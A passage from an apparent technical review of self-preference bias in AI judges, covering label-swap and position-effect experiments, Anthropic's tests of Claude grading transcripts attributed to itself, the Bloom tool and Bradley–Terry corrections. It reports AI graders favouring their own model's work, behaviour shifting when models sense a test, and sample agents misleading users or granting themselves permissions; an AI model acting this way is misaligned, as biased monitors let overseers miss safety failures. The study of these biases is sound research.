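| Opponent | "another model's" | second | 1 |

In the earlier log-odds model, *s* was the own answer's advantage and *b* the advantage of the first slot. Let *L* be the advantage of the label "yours". The judge's log-odds of picking its own answer are then

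- *s* + *b* + *L* in prompt 1,
- *s* − *b* + *L* in prompt 2,
- *s* + *b* − *L* in prompt 3,
- *s* − *b* − *L* in prompt 4.

The average of all four is *s*. The label effect, *L*, is half the difference between the average for the true labels (prompts 1 and 2) and the average for the false ones (prompts 3 and 4). Measuring it doesn't require a gold label, because the same two answers appear under both labellings and their quality cancels out. But *s* combines quality with any preference for the judge's own text, so separating the two requires one of the controls from the previous two sections.

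Now suppose the experimenter always puts the answer labelled "yours" in the first slot. Only prompts 1 and 4 remain, and they reveal the sum *b* + *L* but neither part of it. A judge with a slot advantage of *b* = 1 and no other preference would pick the answer labelled "yours" 73% of the time, and 27% if that label always came second. The same judge would seem to favour its own label in one test and to disfavour it in the other. (Anthropic's tests of Claude, the subject of the next section, also label the options.)

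An experimenter interested only in the effect of labels needs only prompts 1 and 3, which keep the answers in place and swap the labels. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, did this with invented labels about an answer's origin, such as its date or its author's education. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled as the newer one. Swapping the date labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing by 71 points. Neither judge mentioned the date when explaining these choices, so asking a judge for its reasons cannot replace swapping the labels.

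The two-prompt version is less sensitive to the labels when the slot effect is strong. With *s* = 0 and *L* = 0.5, exchanging the labels moves the judge's choices by 24 points if there is no slot effect, but by only about five if *b* = 3. Running all four prompts would at least show that the slot determined most of the verdicts.

### Ten judges and an anonymous label

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, varied true and stated authorship independently for ten judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To keep writing style out of the test, they gave the judges no model-written text to assess. Each model received 200 ready-made, one-sentence story constraints and picked the 20 most useful for a single story. Each did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections. The wording was the same for every model, but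 the models' choices differed enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

The judges rated one selection at a time, so there are no slots and four cells are enough. They scored each selection from 1 to 7 on four criteria: originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how far the constraints depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling). The team ran each prompt three times, shuffling the constraints and the criteria before every run.

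In the blind ratings, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average than other models' selections. The gaps ran from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B. Much of this variation reflected the quality of the selections, since nearly every judge rated Kimi's highly. Chae and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that allowed for each judge's strictness and each selector's quality. Average self-preference was 0.18 points across all ten judges, but 0.00 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. A judge that rates everything alike will seem to favour its own selections if other judges rate them low, which probably happened here.

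The paper's conclusion that self-preference disappears under blind evaluation is true on average. But when the statistical model let the effect vary by judge, the standard deviation between judges was 0.41 points, so some judges may well favour their own selections while others do the opposite.

For the labelled test, the team built 40 pairs for each judge. Each pair matched one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored about equally without being told the source of either. Each model had made only 30 selections, so some must appear in more than one pair. The judge then rated every selection under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model".

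| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the average rating by 0.43 points, and whether the label was true made almost no difference. The effect was largest for dimensionality (0.57) and smallest for coherence (0.29). All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. If the label had no effect, the chance that ten independent judges would all shift in the same direction would be 1 in 512.

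Matching on the judge's blind scores makes the two rows nearly identical whatever the judge prefers, so their similarity does not show that the judges were indifferent to their own work. If a judge overrated its own selections by a full point, the procedure would have paired them with better selections from other models. Chae and colleagues therefore treat the similarity as a check that the matching worked, and their evidence about true authorship comes from the blind ratings alone.

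### What "bidirectional" means

Chae and colleagues use "bidirectional bias" to mean that the "own" label raises a rating above its blind level and the "other" label lowers it below that level. The table gives both changes, in points, and the gap between them.

| Judge | "Own" label | "Other" label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
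| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Six of the ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label and lower ratings under the "other" label. Claude and DeepSeek reliably changed their ratings only under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only under the "other" label. On average across all ten, the "own" label added 0.15 points and the "other" label subtracted 0.28, so about two thirds of the combined effect was a penalty for other models' work. A judge's preference when blind can differ greatly from its response to labels. Qwen3.6-35B rated its own selections well below other models' when blind, yet the labels changed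 its ratings more than any other judge's.

Part of the penalty may come from the mention of AI rather than the distinction between self and other. The label "another language model" states that an AI made the selection, which "your own selection" only implies. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 13 models chose between literary passages by a person and by an AI. They chose the AI passage 34.3 percentage points more often when it was labeled as human-written than when both labels were true. For human readers, the difference was 13.7 points. Testing a label such as "someone else's selection" would show how much of the penalty in the story task comes from the words "language model".

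The split between bonus and penalty is also less certain than the gap. In the prompts that Chae and colleagues print, only the labelled one includes a sentence stating that the selector chose these constraints as the most useful for a story. If that sentence appeared with both labels, it could have shifted both ratings by the same amount, leaving the gap unchanged.

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written and a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On scales from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Relative to the length of the scale, the effect on the overall score was about a third as large as with the story constraints. The drop in feasibility suggests that the label does more than raise scores across the board.

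Ratings of single items can't be used to measure how often a label would change the winner of a comparison. A shift of 0.43 points could easily change which of two selections wins if the judge had scored them within 0.25 of each other, but it would rarely overturn a clear difference in quality.

### Labels that name the source

Panickssery and colleagues had already swapped labels in two-answer comparisons, as a small addition to their news-summary experiments. After each summary, they named its source in brackets, either correctly or with the two sources exchanged. They ran both orders, so the test covers all eight cells.

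| Judge and collection | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 71% | 73% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 58% | 61% | 46% |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 51% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 91% | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 43% | 46% | 40% |
| Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail | 51% | 97% | 97% |

On XSUM, when the labels were swapped, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both preferred the summary labeled as their own, even though another model or a person had written it. True labels hardly changed GPT-4's score, perhaps because it could often recognize its own summaries without them.

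On CNN/DailyMail, both models' scores moved in the same direction but by only five or six points, which Panickssery and colleagues describe as no clear difference. The change was small for GPT-4 partly because its score was already close to 100%. In log-odds, the difference between true and swapped labels was 1.7 on XSUM and 0.7 on CNN/DailyMail. The label therefore affected scores less on the longer CNN/DailyMail summaries, but the drop in its effect was smaller than the percentages suggest.

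Llama 2's scores are hard to explain. A judge that followed labels would score lower when they were swapped, and one that always chose the same slot would score 50%. Llama 2 fit neither pattern. Its preference for its own summaries rose sharply when labels were added, whether they were true or false, so the information in the labels didn't cause the increase.

When a label names a model, the judge's choice can also reflect that model's reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) rotated the names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over 30 blog posts that the three models had written. Gemini chose its own posts as the best 45% of the time without labels, 11% of the time when they were labelled Gemini and 51% of the time when they were labelled Claude. Claude chose its own posts more often under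 its own name, but this is weak evidence of self-preference because all three judges tended to favour that name. The test used only ten titles, and the paper does not report the order in which the posts appeared. Anonymous labels like those of Chae and colleagues avoid the effect of reputation.

A name also works as an "own" label only if the judge knows that the name is its own. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to pair positive and negative words with the names of AI systems. GPT-4o, accessed through OpenAI's API, favoured "GPT" over "Claude" in 51% of pairings, close to chance. It did so in 91% of pairings when given instructions identifying it as ChatGPT, and in less than 1% when given instructions identifying it as Claude. The study tested word associations, not judgments of answers, but most tests of judges also use an API.

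This may help explain why names made so little difference in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues. The eight judges ranked the answers to 200 of the questions again, this time with each answer's true author shown. Their average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so most of the bias didn't depend on seeing a name. Because all the names were true, the experiment can't show how a judge would rank another model's answer if it carried the judge's own name.

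### Accepting a correction instead of choosing a winner

A model can also learn that a text is its own when the text appears as its earlier turn in the conversation. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this kind of cue in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, without asking the model to compare two answers.

They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters. A model wrote a draft, and the researchers kept it if the program found a broken instruction. They then kept one small edit that, according to the program, repaired the fault without breaking anything else. The author accepted or rejected this edit in the conversation where it had written the draft. A different model made the same decision in a new conversation, in which the prompt called the text simply "a draft response". The measure is

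gap = author's rejection rate − fresh reader's rejection rate

Guey and Bougault tested whether model authors resist valid corrections to their own work more than fresh readers do. Across 85 comparisons with four mid-tier models, authors rejected 15.3% of the corrections and fresh readers rejected 20.4%. The author rate minus the reader rate was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the study detected no self-preference.

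Without a comparison, the answer has no first or second position, so position bias cannot affect its score. Nor can the strength of an opposing answer. The program also provides a reliable gold label, because every edit repairs the fault it was meant to repair.

Yes-or-no decisions are also biased, though, because some models reject more edits than others, whoever wrote the draft. Here the author and the fresh reader were always different models. The four authors rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of edits, while their fresh readers rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. Llama 3.3 70B's gap of −28.2 points is therefore due more to its strict readers than to Llama itself, and strict readers of the other models' drafts could have hidden some of those authors' resistance to edits. Guey and Bougault recommend having every other model read each draft. One could also show the draft to the same model in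 a new conversation, which would hold strictness constant and isolate the effect of the conversation. Any preference the model has for its own style would affect both conditions and cancel out.

The experiment also no longer measures which of two answers a model prefers. A model may agree that its reply should have been in capitals and still rate that reply above a better one from another model. The edits were small, left little room for differences in taste, and were all good, so a model that accepted every edit would show no gap. Guey and Bougault caution that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

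When authors did reject a correction, 38 of the 39 reasons they gave were flaws in the edit, and only one was a preference for the original. These may not have been the actual reasons, given how rarely the judges tested by Marioriyad and colleagues mentioned the labels that had swayed them.

An early pilot used a stated label instead. Two models accepted 44.3% of the good edits when the prompt called the text "a draft you wrote" and 43.5% of the same edits when it attributed the draft to another AI model. With only 11 drafts, the pilot could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Chae and colleagues found.

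In other tasks, a text's place in the conversation seems to matter more. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In 10 of 12 settings, the model openly rejected the claim significantly more often, by 23 to 93 points, when the researchers repeated it as a message from an outside source. Some of that increase may come from the repetition, because the version without an outside source stated the claim only once. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that a model's ratings of code barely changed when it was told who wrote the code, but were more lenient when it had just written the code in the same conversation.

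## Anthropic's tests of self-preference in Claude

Anthropic, which develops Claude, publishes tests of self-preference in its system cards, the safety and capability reports that accompany new models. Anthropic tells the model which work is supposedly its own, so the tests mainly measure how the model responds to stated authorship. In 2025 the model chose among several options, but by 2026 it was scoring one transcript at a time. Scoring transcripts separately removes the effect of answer position but also changes what the result means.

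### Choosing a poem or a set of benchmark scores

In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic describes two tasks. In one, the model saw benchmark scores for several leading AI models and had to choose the best model. In the other, it chose its favourite from a group of poems, each under a different AI model's name. Control prompts replaced the names with code names, so that the judge could not know which option was meant to be its own. The measure is

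self-preference = probability of choosing the own option under real names − probability of choosing the same option under code names

Subtracting the control, in which the judge's own poem appears under a code name, can cancel the effect of answer order. Suppose a judge sees four equally good poems and chooses the first 55% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. If the poem labelled as its own comes first, a simple count of wins gives 55%, compared with 25% for an unbiased judge. But the judge also picks that poem 55% of the time when it is in the same slot under a code name, so the difference is zero. In any other slot, both rates are 15%, so the difference is still zero.

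As with the matched control, this works only if the judge's own option appears in each slot as often in one version as in the other, and if position affects the judge's choice equally in both. An undecided judge may use real names rather than position to choose, and a judge can favor a code name for the name itself, as Claude-v1 favored "Assistant A" in 2023.

A strong slot effect can still hide part of a real preference, as it can in paired comparisons. In the table, putting the judge's own name on a poem adds 1 to the log-odds that the judge chooses it.

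| Chance of choosing first slot / each other slot, under code names | Gain if own poem is first | Gain if own poem is elsewhere | Average over four slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% | 22.5 points | 22.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 55% / 15% | 21.9 points | 17.4 points | 18.5 points |
| 97% / 1% | 1.9 points | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |

All three judges respond equally strongly to their own name, but the third would look almost impartial.

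Anthropic ran many permutations of each prompt, and the one example it gives is changing which poem went with which model. The card does not mention varying the order of the options, though changing the pairings may also have varied the position of Claude's name. If the poems stayed in place and the names moved, Claude's name would have appeared in every position. If the names stayed in a fixed list and the poems moved, Claude's name would always have appeared in the same position. The code-name control would still prevent a false preference in the second case, but the result would apply only to that position.

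On the poems, each of the four models tested (Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5) was significantly more likely to choose the poem attributed to it, and Sonnet 4.5 showed the smallest bias. On the benchmark scores, Sonnet 4 favoured itself strongly and Sonnet 4.5 slightly, while both Opus models were biased against themselves.

A negative result on the benchmark scores is hard to interpret without the control rate. If a model picks a strong set of scores 95% of the time under a code name, learning that the scores are its own can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points but could lower it by up to 95. The real names also identify every competitor, so the judge may be responding to reputations. In the blog-post experiment described earlier, ChatGPT and Gemini also tended to favour posts labelled "Claude". Giving the same poems to judges from other companies would show how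 much of the effect is specific to Claude judging itself.

Anthropic also had an automated investigator look for subtle biases in open conversation. Sonnet 4.5 slightly favoured itself when fictional users asked whether to use it or another model, even if the alternative had marginally better figures. In one case, it recommended a competitor that had outperformed the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, but added that the user should consider newer Claude models. These conversations have no answer positions that could bias the result, but they also lack a code-name control. Mentioning newer models may also simply be good advice.

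### Bloom: a new set of scenarios for each run

Three months later, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, introduced a tool that generates tests of this kind automatically. The researcher supplies a description of a behaviour and, optionally, some example conversations. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. A model analyses what the researcher wants to measure.
2. It invents scenarios that might produce the behaviour.
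3. It plays them out with the model under test, writing the user's messages itself.
4. A grading model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour.

The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues tested the same four Claude models for self-preference on three sets of 50 scenarios each. They supplied four examples modelled on the Sonnet 4.5 card, in which Sonnet 4 had favoured itself. In a typical scenario, the model under test saw several poems, code snippets or interviews, one of them attributed to it, and was asked to pick the best.

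Bloom's self-preference score has no code-name control. It counts any choice of the judge's own option as self-preference, so an impartial judge choosing among three equally good options would score 33%. Gupta and colleagues did not control the order of the options because they assumed any effect would be equal across their experiments. But the effect could differ even if every model saw the same orders, because judges favour different positions.

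For example, suppose a judge's own option comes first in half of the three-option scenarios and later in the rest. A judge that chooses the first slot 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time would choose its own option 42.5% of the time. A judge with no position bias would do so 33% of the time. Neither judge has any self-preference, but the first would rank as more biased toward itself.

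Bloom nevertheless reproduced the card's ranking, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. This was presumably the ranking from the poems, since both Opus models showed less self-preference than Sonnet 4.5 on the benchmark scores. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a complete match by luck is unlikely. However, the examples came from the same type of test, so the match is more a check that Bloom can imitate the card's test than independent evidence about the models.

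Opus 4.1 served as Bloom's evaluator, so it also graded its own behaviour. This probably matters little here, because it is usually clear which option a model chose. On 40 conversations covering a range of behaviours, Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

### How stable was the ranking?

Gupta and colleagues then varied Bloom's settings and measured whether the four models kept their places. They used Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same average rank. For *m* rankings of *n* models,

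*W* = 12 × *S* / (*m*² × (*n*³ − *n*))

*S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average rank total. The last column of the table gives the average correlation between two of the rankings, calculated from *W* as (*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1).

| Setting varied | Values | Kendall's *W* | *p* | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example conversations | 0 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
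| Maximum length of conversation | 1, 2, 5 and 10 turns | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | four levels | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.2 |

*Bloom* concludes that rankings were mostly robust to changes in the examples and conversation length, but more sensitive to the evaluator's reasoning effort. However, *W* can make agreement look stronger than it is when there are few rankings. Four random rankings give a *W* of 0.25 on average, so 0.38 indicates only weak agreement.

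Much of the agreement in the first two rows could come from Sonnet 4.5 alone. If one of four models always comes last and the other three are ordered at random, *W* averages 0.68 over five rankings and 0.70 over four. The observed values of 0.66 and 0.63 are slightly lower. They support the finding that Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself least, but they provide little evidence of a stable order among the other three.

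The *W* of 0.38 also conflicts with Gupta and colleagues' statement that Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate in every configuration. Elsewhere they write that it had the lowest rate in nearly all of them. If one model ranked last every time, without ties, *W* would be at least 0.60, so Sonnet 4.5 must have ranked higher, or tied, at one or more levels of evaluator reasoning.

The number of examples also changed the kind of self-preference that Bloom measured. Without examples, Opus 4.1 tended to invent scenarios with no explicit label. It might ask the model to rank three anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method like Claude's, or three programs, one in Claude's style. Those scenarios test whether a model favours work that resembles its own. With even one example, the scenarios instead tested how the model responded to an explicit label, and the rate of self-preference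 rose, though further examples had little additional effect.

### What varying the scenarios costs

Bloom normally writes new scenarios on every run, even from the same starting description, which keeps a finding from depending on one poem or prompt. But Gupta and colleagues caution that Bloom is less suitable for a test that must change exactly one word or keep conditions identical. Bloom can also run fixed prompts, which avoids this problem.

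Without fixed prompts, the experimenter can't subtract the result of a code-name version of the same scenario, so the score still includes the effects of option quality and slot. The experimenter also can't repeat one prompt and swap its options to separate an order effect from random variation. Two models' scores may also differ because one model happened to receive more scenarios in which its own option was better or came first.

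Changing the scenarios between models also makes comparisons less precise. With 150 scenarios per model and rates near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of 5.8 percentage points. If both models faced the same scenarios, a scenario that elicited self-preference in one would often elicit it in the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error would be 4.1 points.

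### When the judge declines to judge

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer reduced its measured self-preference, with the biggest drop between medium and high effort. Gupta and colleagues found that this happened because the model more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it spread its choices more evenly.

A refusal lowers Bloom's score because it counts as a conversation without self-preference. If *r* is the share of refusals and *q* is the share of the remaining decisions that go to the own option, then

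score = (1 − *r*) × *q*

The score can therefore fall even if *q* stays the same. "Declining to judge its own option" could mean giving no verdict or setting that option aside and choosing among the others. The table shows both possibilities for an invented judge that sees 100 scenarios with three options each.

| Behaviour | Own option | Another option | No verdict | Score | Own share of verdicts |
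|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Gives no verdict in half of all cases | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30% | 60% |
| Sets its own option aside in half of all cases | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30% | 30% |

The second and third judges have the same score, but only the third gives its competitors more wins. On a leaderboard, the third judge would penalize its own model, while the second would leave half the comparisons undecided and favour itself as much as before in the rest. Excluding refusals does not fully solve the problem, because the cases a judge decides may differ from those it declines. Reporting all three counts would show what changed.

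Refusals can also distort a comparison with code names. If the second judge chose each option a third of the time under code names, its score would be 30 − 33, or about −3 points. It would appear to disfavour itself slightly, even though 60% of its verdicts go to its own option. The Sonnet 4.5 card does not include a count of refusals, so it is unclear whether they contributed to the two Opus models' negative results.

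A model that declares a conflict of interest is behaving well in one sense, but it can do so only if it knows or suspects that it has one. In an ordinary blind comparison, it may not realize that one of the answers is its own. More reasoning could then leave its self-preference unchanged. (The reasoning experiment used no example conversations, so some of its scenarios probably relied on hints about authorship, and Sonnet 4 may have had to work out which option was its own.)

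Claude's measured self-preference may also fall when it suspects it is being tested. In two-turn conversations with Sonnet 4.5, self-preference tended to be lower when the model seemed aware of a test, and also when the scenario was unrealistic or invalid. Removing all three kinds of conversation slightly raised the measured rate.

### Scoring one transcript at a time

Anthropic uses Claude models to grade the behaviour of other Claude models, and its 2026 tests address the more practical concern that a lenient grader could hide a safety problem. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, the blogger Mowshowitz asked how anyone could trust the evaluation if Claude is always evaluating Claude.

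In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes a test built around this situation. The grader reads a transcript of an AI agent at work and scores how safely the agent behaved. In some transcripts the agent does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself more permissions. The prompt states that the author was either Claude or another frontier model, and the measure is

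favouritism = average score when the stated author is Claude − average score when it is another frontier model

A small Haiku-class model, different from all the graders, wrote every transcript, so the actual author stays the same while the stated author changes. The grader sees only one transcript, so there is no competing answer and no effect of answer order.

Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts that it believed Claude had written, especially when its instructions reminded it that it was Claude. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured them by less than 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Sonnet 4.6 was in between, and noticeably favoured them in three of the four versions of the prompt.

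The test always states an author, unlike the label experiment by Chae and colleagues, so it cannot show whether the grader is lenient towards Claude or harsh towards other models. In an audit, leniency towards Claude would hide faults, while harshness towards competitors would distort comparisons between companies.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the September results. This time all the transcripts showed unacceptable behaviour, and each was scored twice, once under each statement about its author. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, although the difference was only 0.1 points out of 10. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and its card also has a section on self-serving bias, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

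An average difference of 0.1 points could mean that the grader scores every transcript slightly higher, or that it adds five points to one transcript in 50 and leaves the rest unchanged. The second would be much more worrying in an audit looking for rare but serious failures. The distribution of the differences would show which is closer to the truth. If the scores are whole numbers and the Claude label never lowers one, the label could move at most a tenth of the transcripts across any given pass mark.

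These small numbers do not show that Claude has become fairer since the poem test. Choosing a favourite poem is a matter of taste, so a label can easily influence the verdict. An agent that misleads its user deserves a low score whichever model it is, and if the transcript would already get the lowest score under another model's name, the grader cannot score it any lower. As with the story ratings, a shift that barely changes an average score could still decide a choice between equally good options.

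The transcript test also deliberately leaves out self-recognition, although the September card calls the result "self-recognition bias". In a real audit, the grader might not be told that Claude wrote the transcript and would have to recognize this from the text. If it recognized Claude's transcripts half the time, and recognition had the same effect as being told, the average leniency would be half the measured figure. But being told may have a weaker effect than other cues, as it did when Khullar and colleagues had models rate code.

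A Claude grader could also overlook a fault because it would make the same mistake itself. Testing for that would require a matched control with real transcripts from the grader's own model.

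## Estimating slot and authorship effects together

Anthropic's 2026 tests avoid slot effects by showing the judge one transcript at a time, which gives up the comparison between answers. An experimenter who wants to keep the comparison can fit one statistical model to every verdict, with separate terms for answer quality, slot and authorship, instead of averaging reversed verdicts or discarding them.

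### Adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model

The usual starting point is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each item a strength, θ, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths:

P(*i* beats *j*) = σ(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*)

The items being compared are the models that wrote the answers. A model one unit stronger than its opponent wins 73% of the time, and a model two units stronger wins 88%.

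Davidson and Beaver (1977) extended the model to cases where the order of presentation matters, by multiplying the odds of whichever item comes first by a constant. In log-odds this becomes an added term, and a further term can represent authorship:

log-odds that judge *k* picks *i* over *j* = θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ* + *a* × *bₖ* + *gₖ* × (*oᵢ* − *oⱼ*)

- θ*ᵢ* and θ*ⱼ* are the strengths of the two models' answers, the same for every judge.
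- *a* is +1 if *i*'s answer is in the first slot and −1 if it is in the second.
- *bₖ* is judge *k*'s slot effect, positive if the judge favours the first slot.
- *oᵢ* is 1 if judge *k* wrote *i*'s answer and 0 otherwise, and likewise for *oⱼ*.
- *gₖ* is the extra log-odds that judge *k* gives its own answers.

The formula splits the own-answer advantage *s* from the earlier examples into a part due to quality and a part due to self-preference. Researchers can also study family preference by setting *oᵢ* to 1 for any answer from the judge's model family.

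### Two judges and two models

In this example, models A and B answer the same questions, and each model judges every pair of answers in both orders. A's real advantage is *q* = θ_A − θ_B. The values below are based on *q* = 0.4, slot effects of *b*_A = 1 and *b*_B = −0.5, and own-answer effects of *g*_A = 0.6 and *g*_B = 0.2.

| Judge | First slot | Log-odds of picking A's answer | Value | Probability |
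|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's answer | *q* + *b*_A + *g*_A | 2.0 | 88% |
| A | B's answer | *q* − *b*_A + *g*_A | 0.0 | 50% |
| B | A's answer | *q* + *b*_B − *g*_B | −0.3 | 43% |
| B | B's answer | *q* − *b*_B − *g*_B | 0.7 | 67% |

A judge's slot effect is half the gap between its two rows, so it is 1 for judge A and −0.5 for judge B. The average of the two rows is *q* + *g*_A = 1.0 for judge A and *q* − *g*_B = 0.2 for judge B.

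Judge A's verdicts alone are not enough to divide the 1.0 between quality and self-preference. A's answers might be a full unit better and the judge impartial, or the answers might be no better and the judge heavily biased. Judge B's verdicts help, because subtracting the two averages removes *q* and leaves *g*_A + *g*_B = 0.8. However, each judge's share of that 0.8 is still unknown. If the experimenter assumes equal self-preference, each judge gets 0.4, which is wrong for both.

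A third judge that wrote neither answer and is not biased toward either model would give an average of 0.4, which is *q*. The other two effects can then be calculated. A gold label from people could also provide *q*.

If each model has a single strength, the slot effect can be estimated without showing every pair in both orders. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that it is enough for the comparisons to contain a loop in which the order terms do not cancel. Suppose A's answers always come before B's, B's before C's and C's before A's. Adding the three log-odds cancels the strengths and leaves 3*b*. A test that only compares a judge's own answers with those of several opponents, and always puts the judge's answers first, contains no loop. Its results therefore can't show whether the judge is a strong model or favors the first slot.

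| Quantity | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| One judge's slot effect | The same pairs in both orders, or a suitable loop |
| The sum of two judges' own-answer effects | Both judges on the same pairs, with slot effects estimated |
| Each judge's own-answer effect | The same, plus a neutral judge or a gold label |
| A slot effect that changes with authorship | Both orders, for pairs with and without the judge's own answer |

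### Why more verdicts from one judge do not help

One judge can't separate its self-preference, *g*, from its own model's strength, θ, by comparing its own answers with those of other models, however many it includes. The two always appear as the sum θ + *g*, so raising *g* by 1 and lowering θ by 1 leaves every predicted probability the same.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for any fixed trait of an answer, and they list authorship by the judge's own family as one such trait. Their experiments tested elaboration instead. They built short factual answers of known quality and padded some of them with impressive but empty clauses. Then they fixed the judge's preference for elaboration at various values, refitted the rest of the model and checked whether it fitted the verdicts any worse. The fit did not change in any of the 48 sets of answers.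 Increasing the number of comparisons per set from 240 to 6,320 made no difference.

Software may still print an estimate when the data cannot separate self-preference from model strength. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible, and here the prior determines the split between the two. Suppose a judge's verdicts put its own model one unit above four equally good rivals. With a standard normal prior on the strengths and a wide prior on self-preference (a standard deviation of 3.2), the formula that Xu and colleagues derive attributes 0.89 of that unit to bias. For the same verdicts, narrowing the second prior to a standard deviation of 1 reduces this to 0.44.

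Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting the same content with and without elaboration, so the trait varied while the strength stayed the same. Authorship is harder to vary in this way. Moving the label "yours" from one text to another leaves the texts unchanged, but it measures the response to a label. Rewriting an answer in the judge's own style may change its quality. A panel of judges avoids both difficulties because the same text is one judge's own answer and another model's answer to every other judge.

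### DIAL: slot effects first, human preferences second

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, each of which saw every pair in both orders. The answers came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, and from two smaller benchmarks, MT-Bench and PandaLM. All three include human preferences.

The method estimates a separate slot effect and set of model strengths for each judge. It then finds the ranking the judges share and adjusts it using a limited number of human votes. Removing the slot effect shows what a judge prefers when position doesn't matter, but that preference may still differ from what people prefer.

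To test the first step, Cai and colleagues took five judges known to be sensitive to order, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and showed them 95% of the pairs in one order and 5% in the reverse. A model that ignored order then predicted held-out human votes much worse, while the versions with a slot term stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose by position alone.

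Cai and colleagues also show how much of a preference averaging the two orders hides. When two answers are close, the fraction of the judge's preference that remains, in log-odds, is:

fraction left ≈ 4 × σ(*b*) × (1 − σ(*b*))

This is 79% for a slot effect of 1 and 18% for a slot effect of 3. A slot term in the model corrects for this, provided the model is right.

In simulations, the second step greatly reduced the need for human votes. With 200 votes or fewer, a ranking from the votes alone had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the true ranking, compared with 0.98 for the judges' common ranking after it was adjusted to the votes. That simulation favoured the method because people and judges shared an underlying ranking. In another, where human preferences differed from the judges' common ranking, a version that relied fully on the judges stopped improving as votes were added.

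*DIAL* has no authorship term, so if a judge overrated its own model, the excess would remain in that judge's strength estimate for the model after the slot correction. One could look for this excess by comparing the estimate with those from other judges or from people, and *g* formalizes this comparison.

### BayesJudge: one slot effect per judge

*BayesJudge* gives each pair of answers its own preference and its own tendency to produce ties, instead of giving each model one strength. It therefore needs both orders of the same pair. The main test on real data used 1,000 pairs of news summaries, with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers, and allowed judges to declare ties. No judge had written any of the summaries, so the results cover only slot effects.

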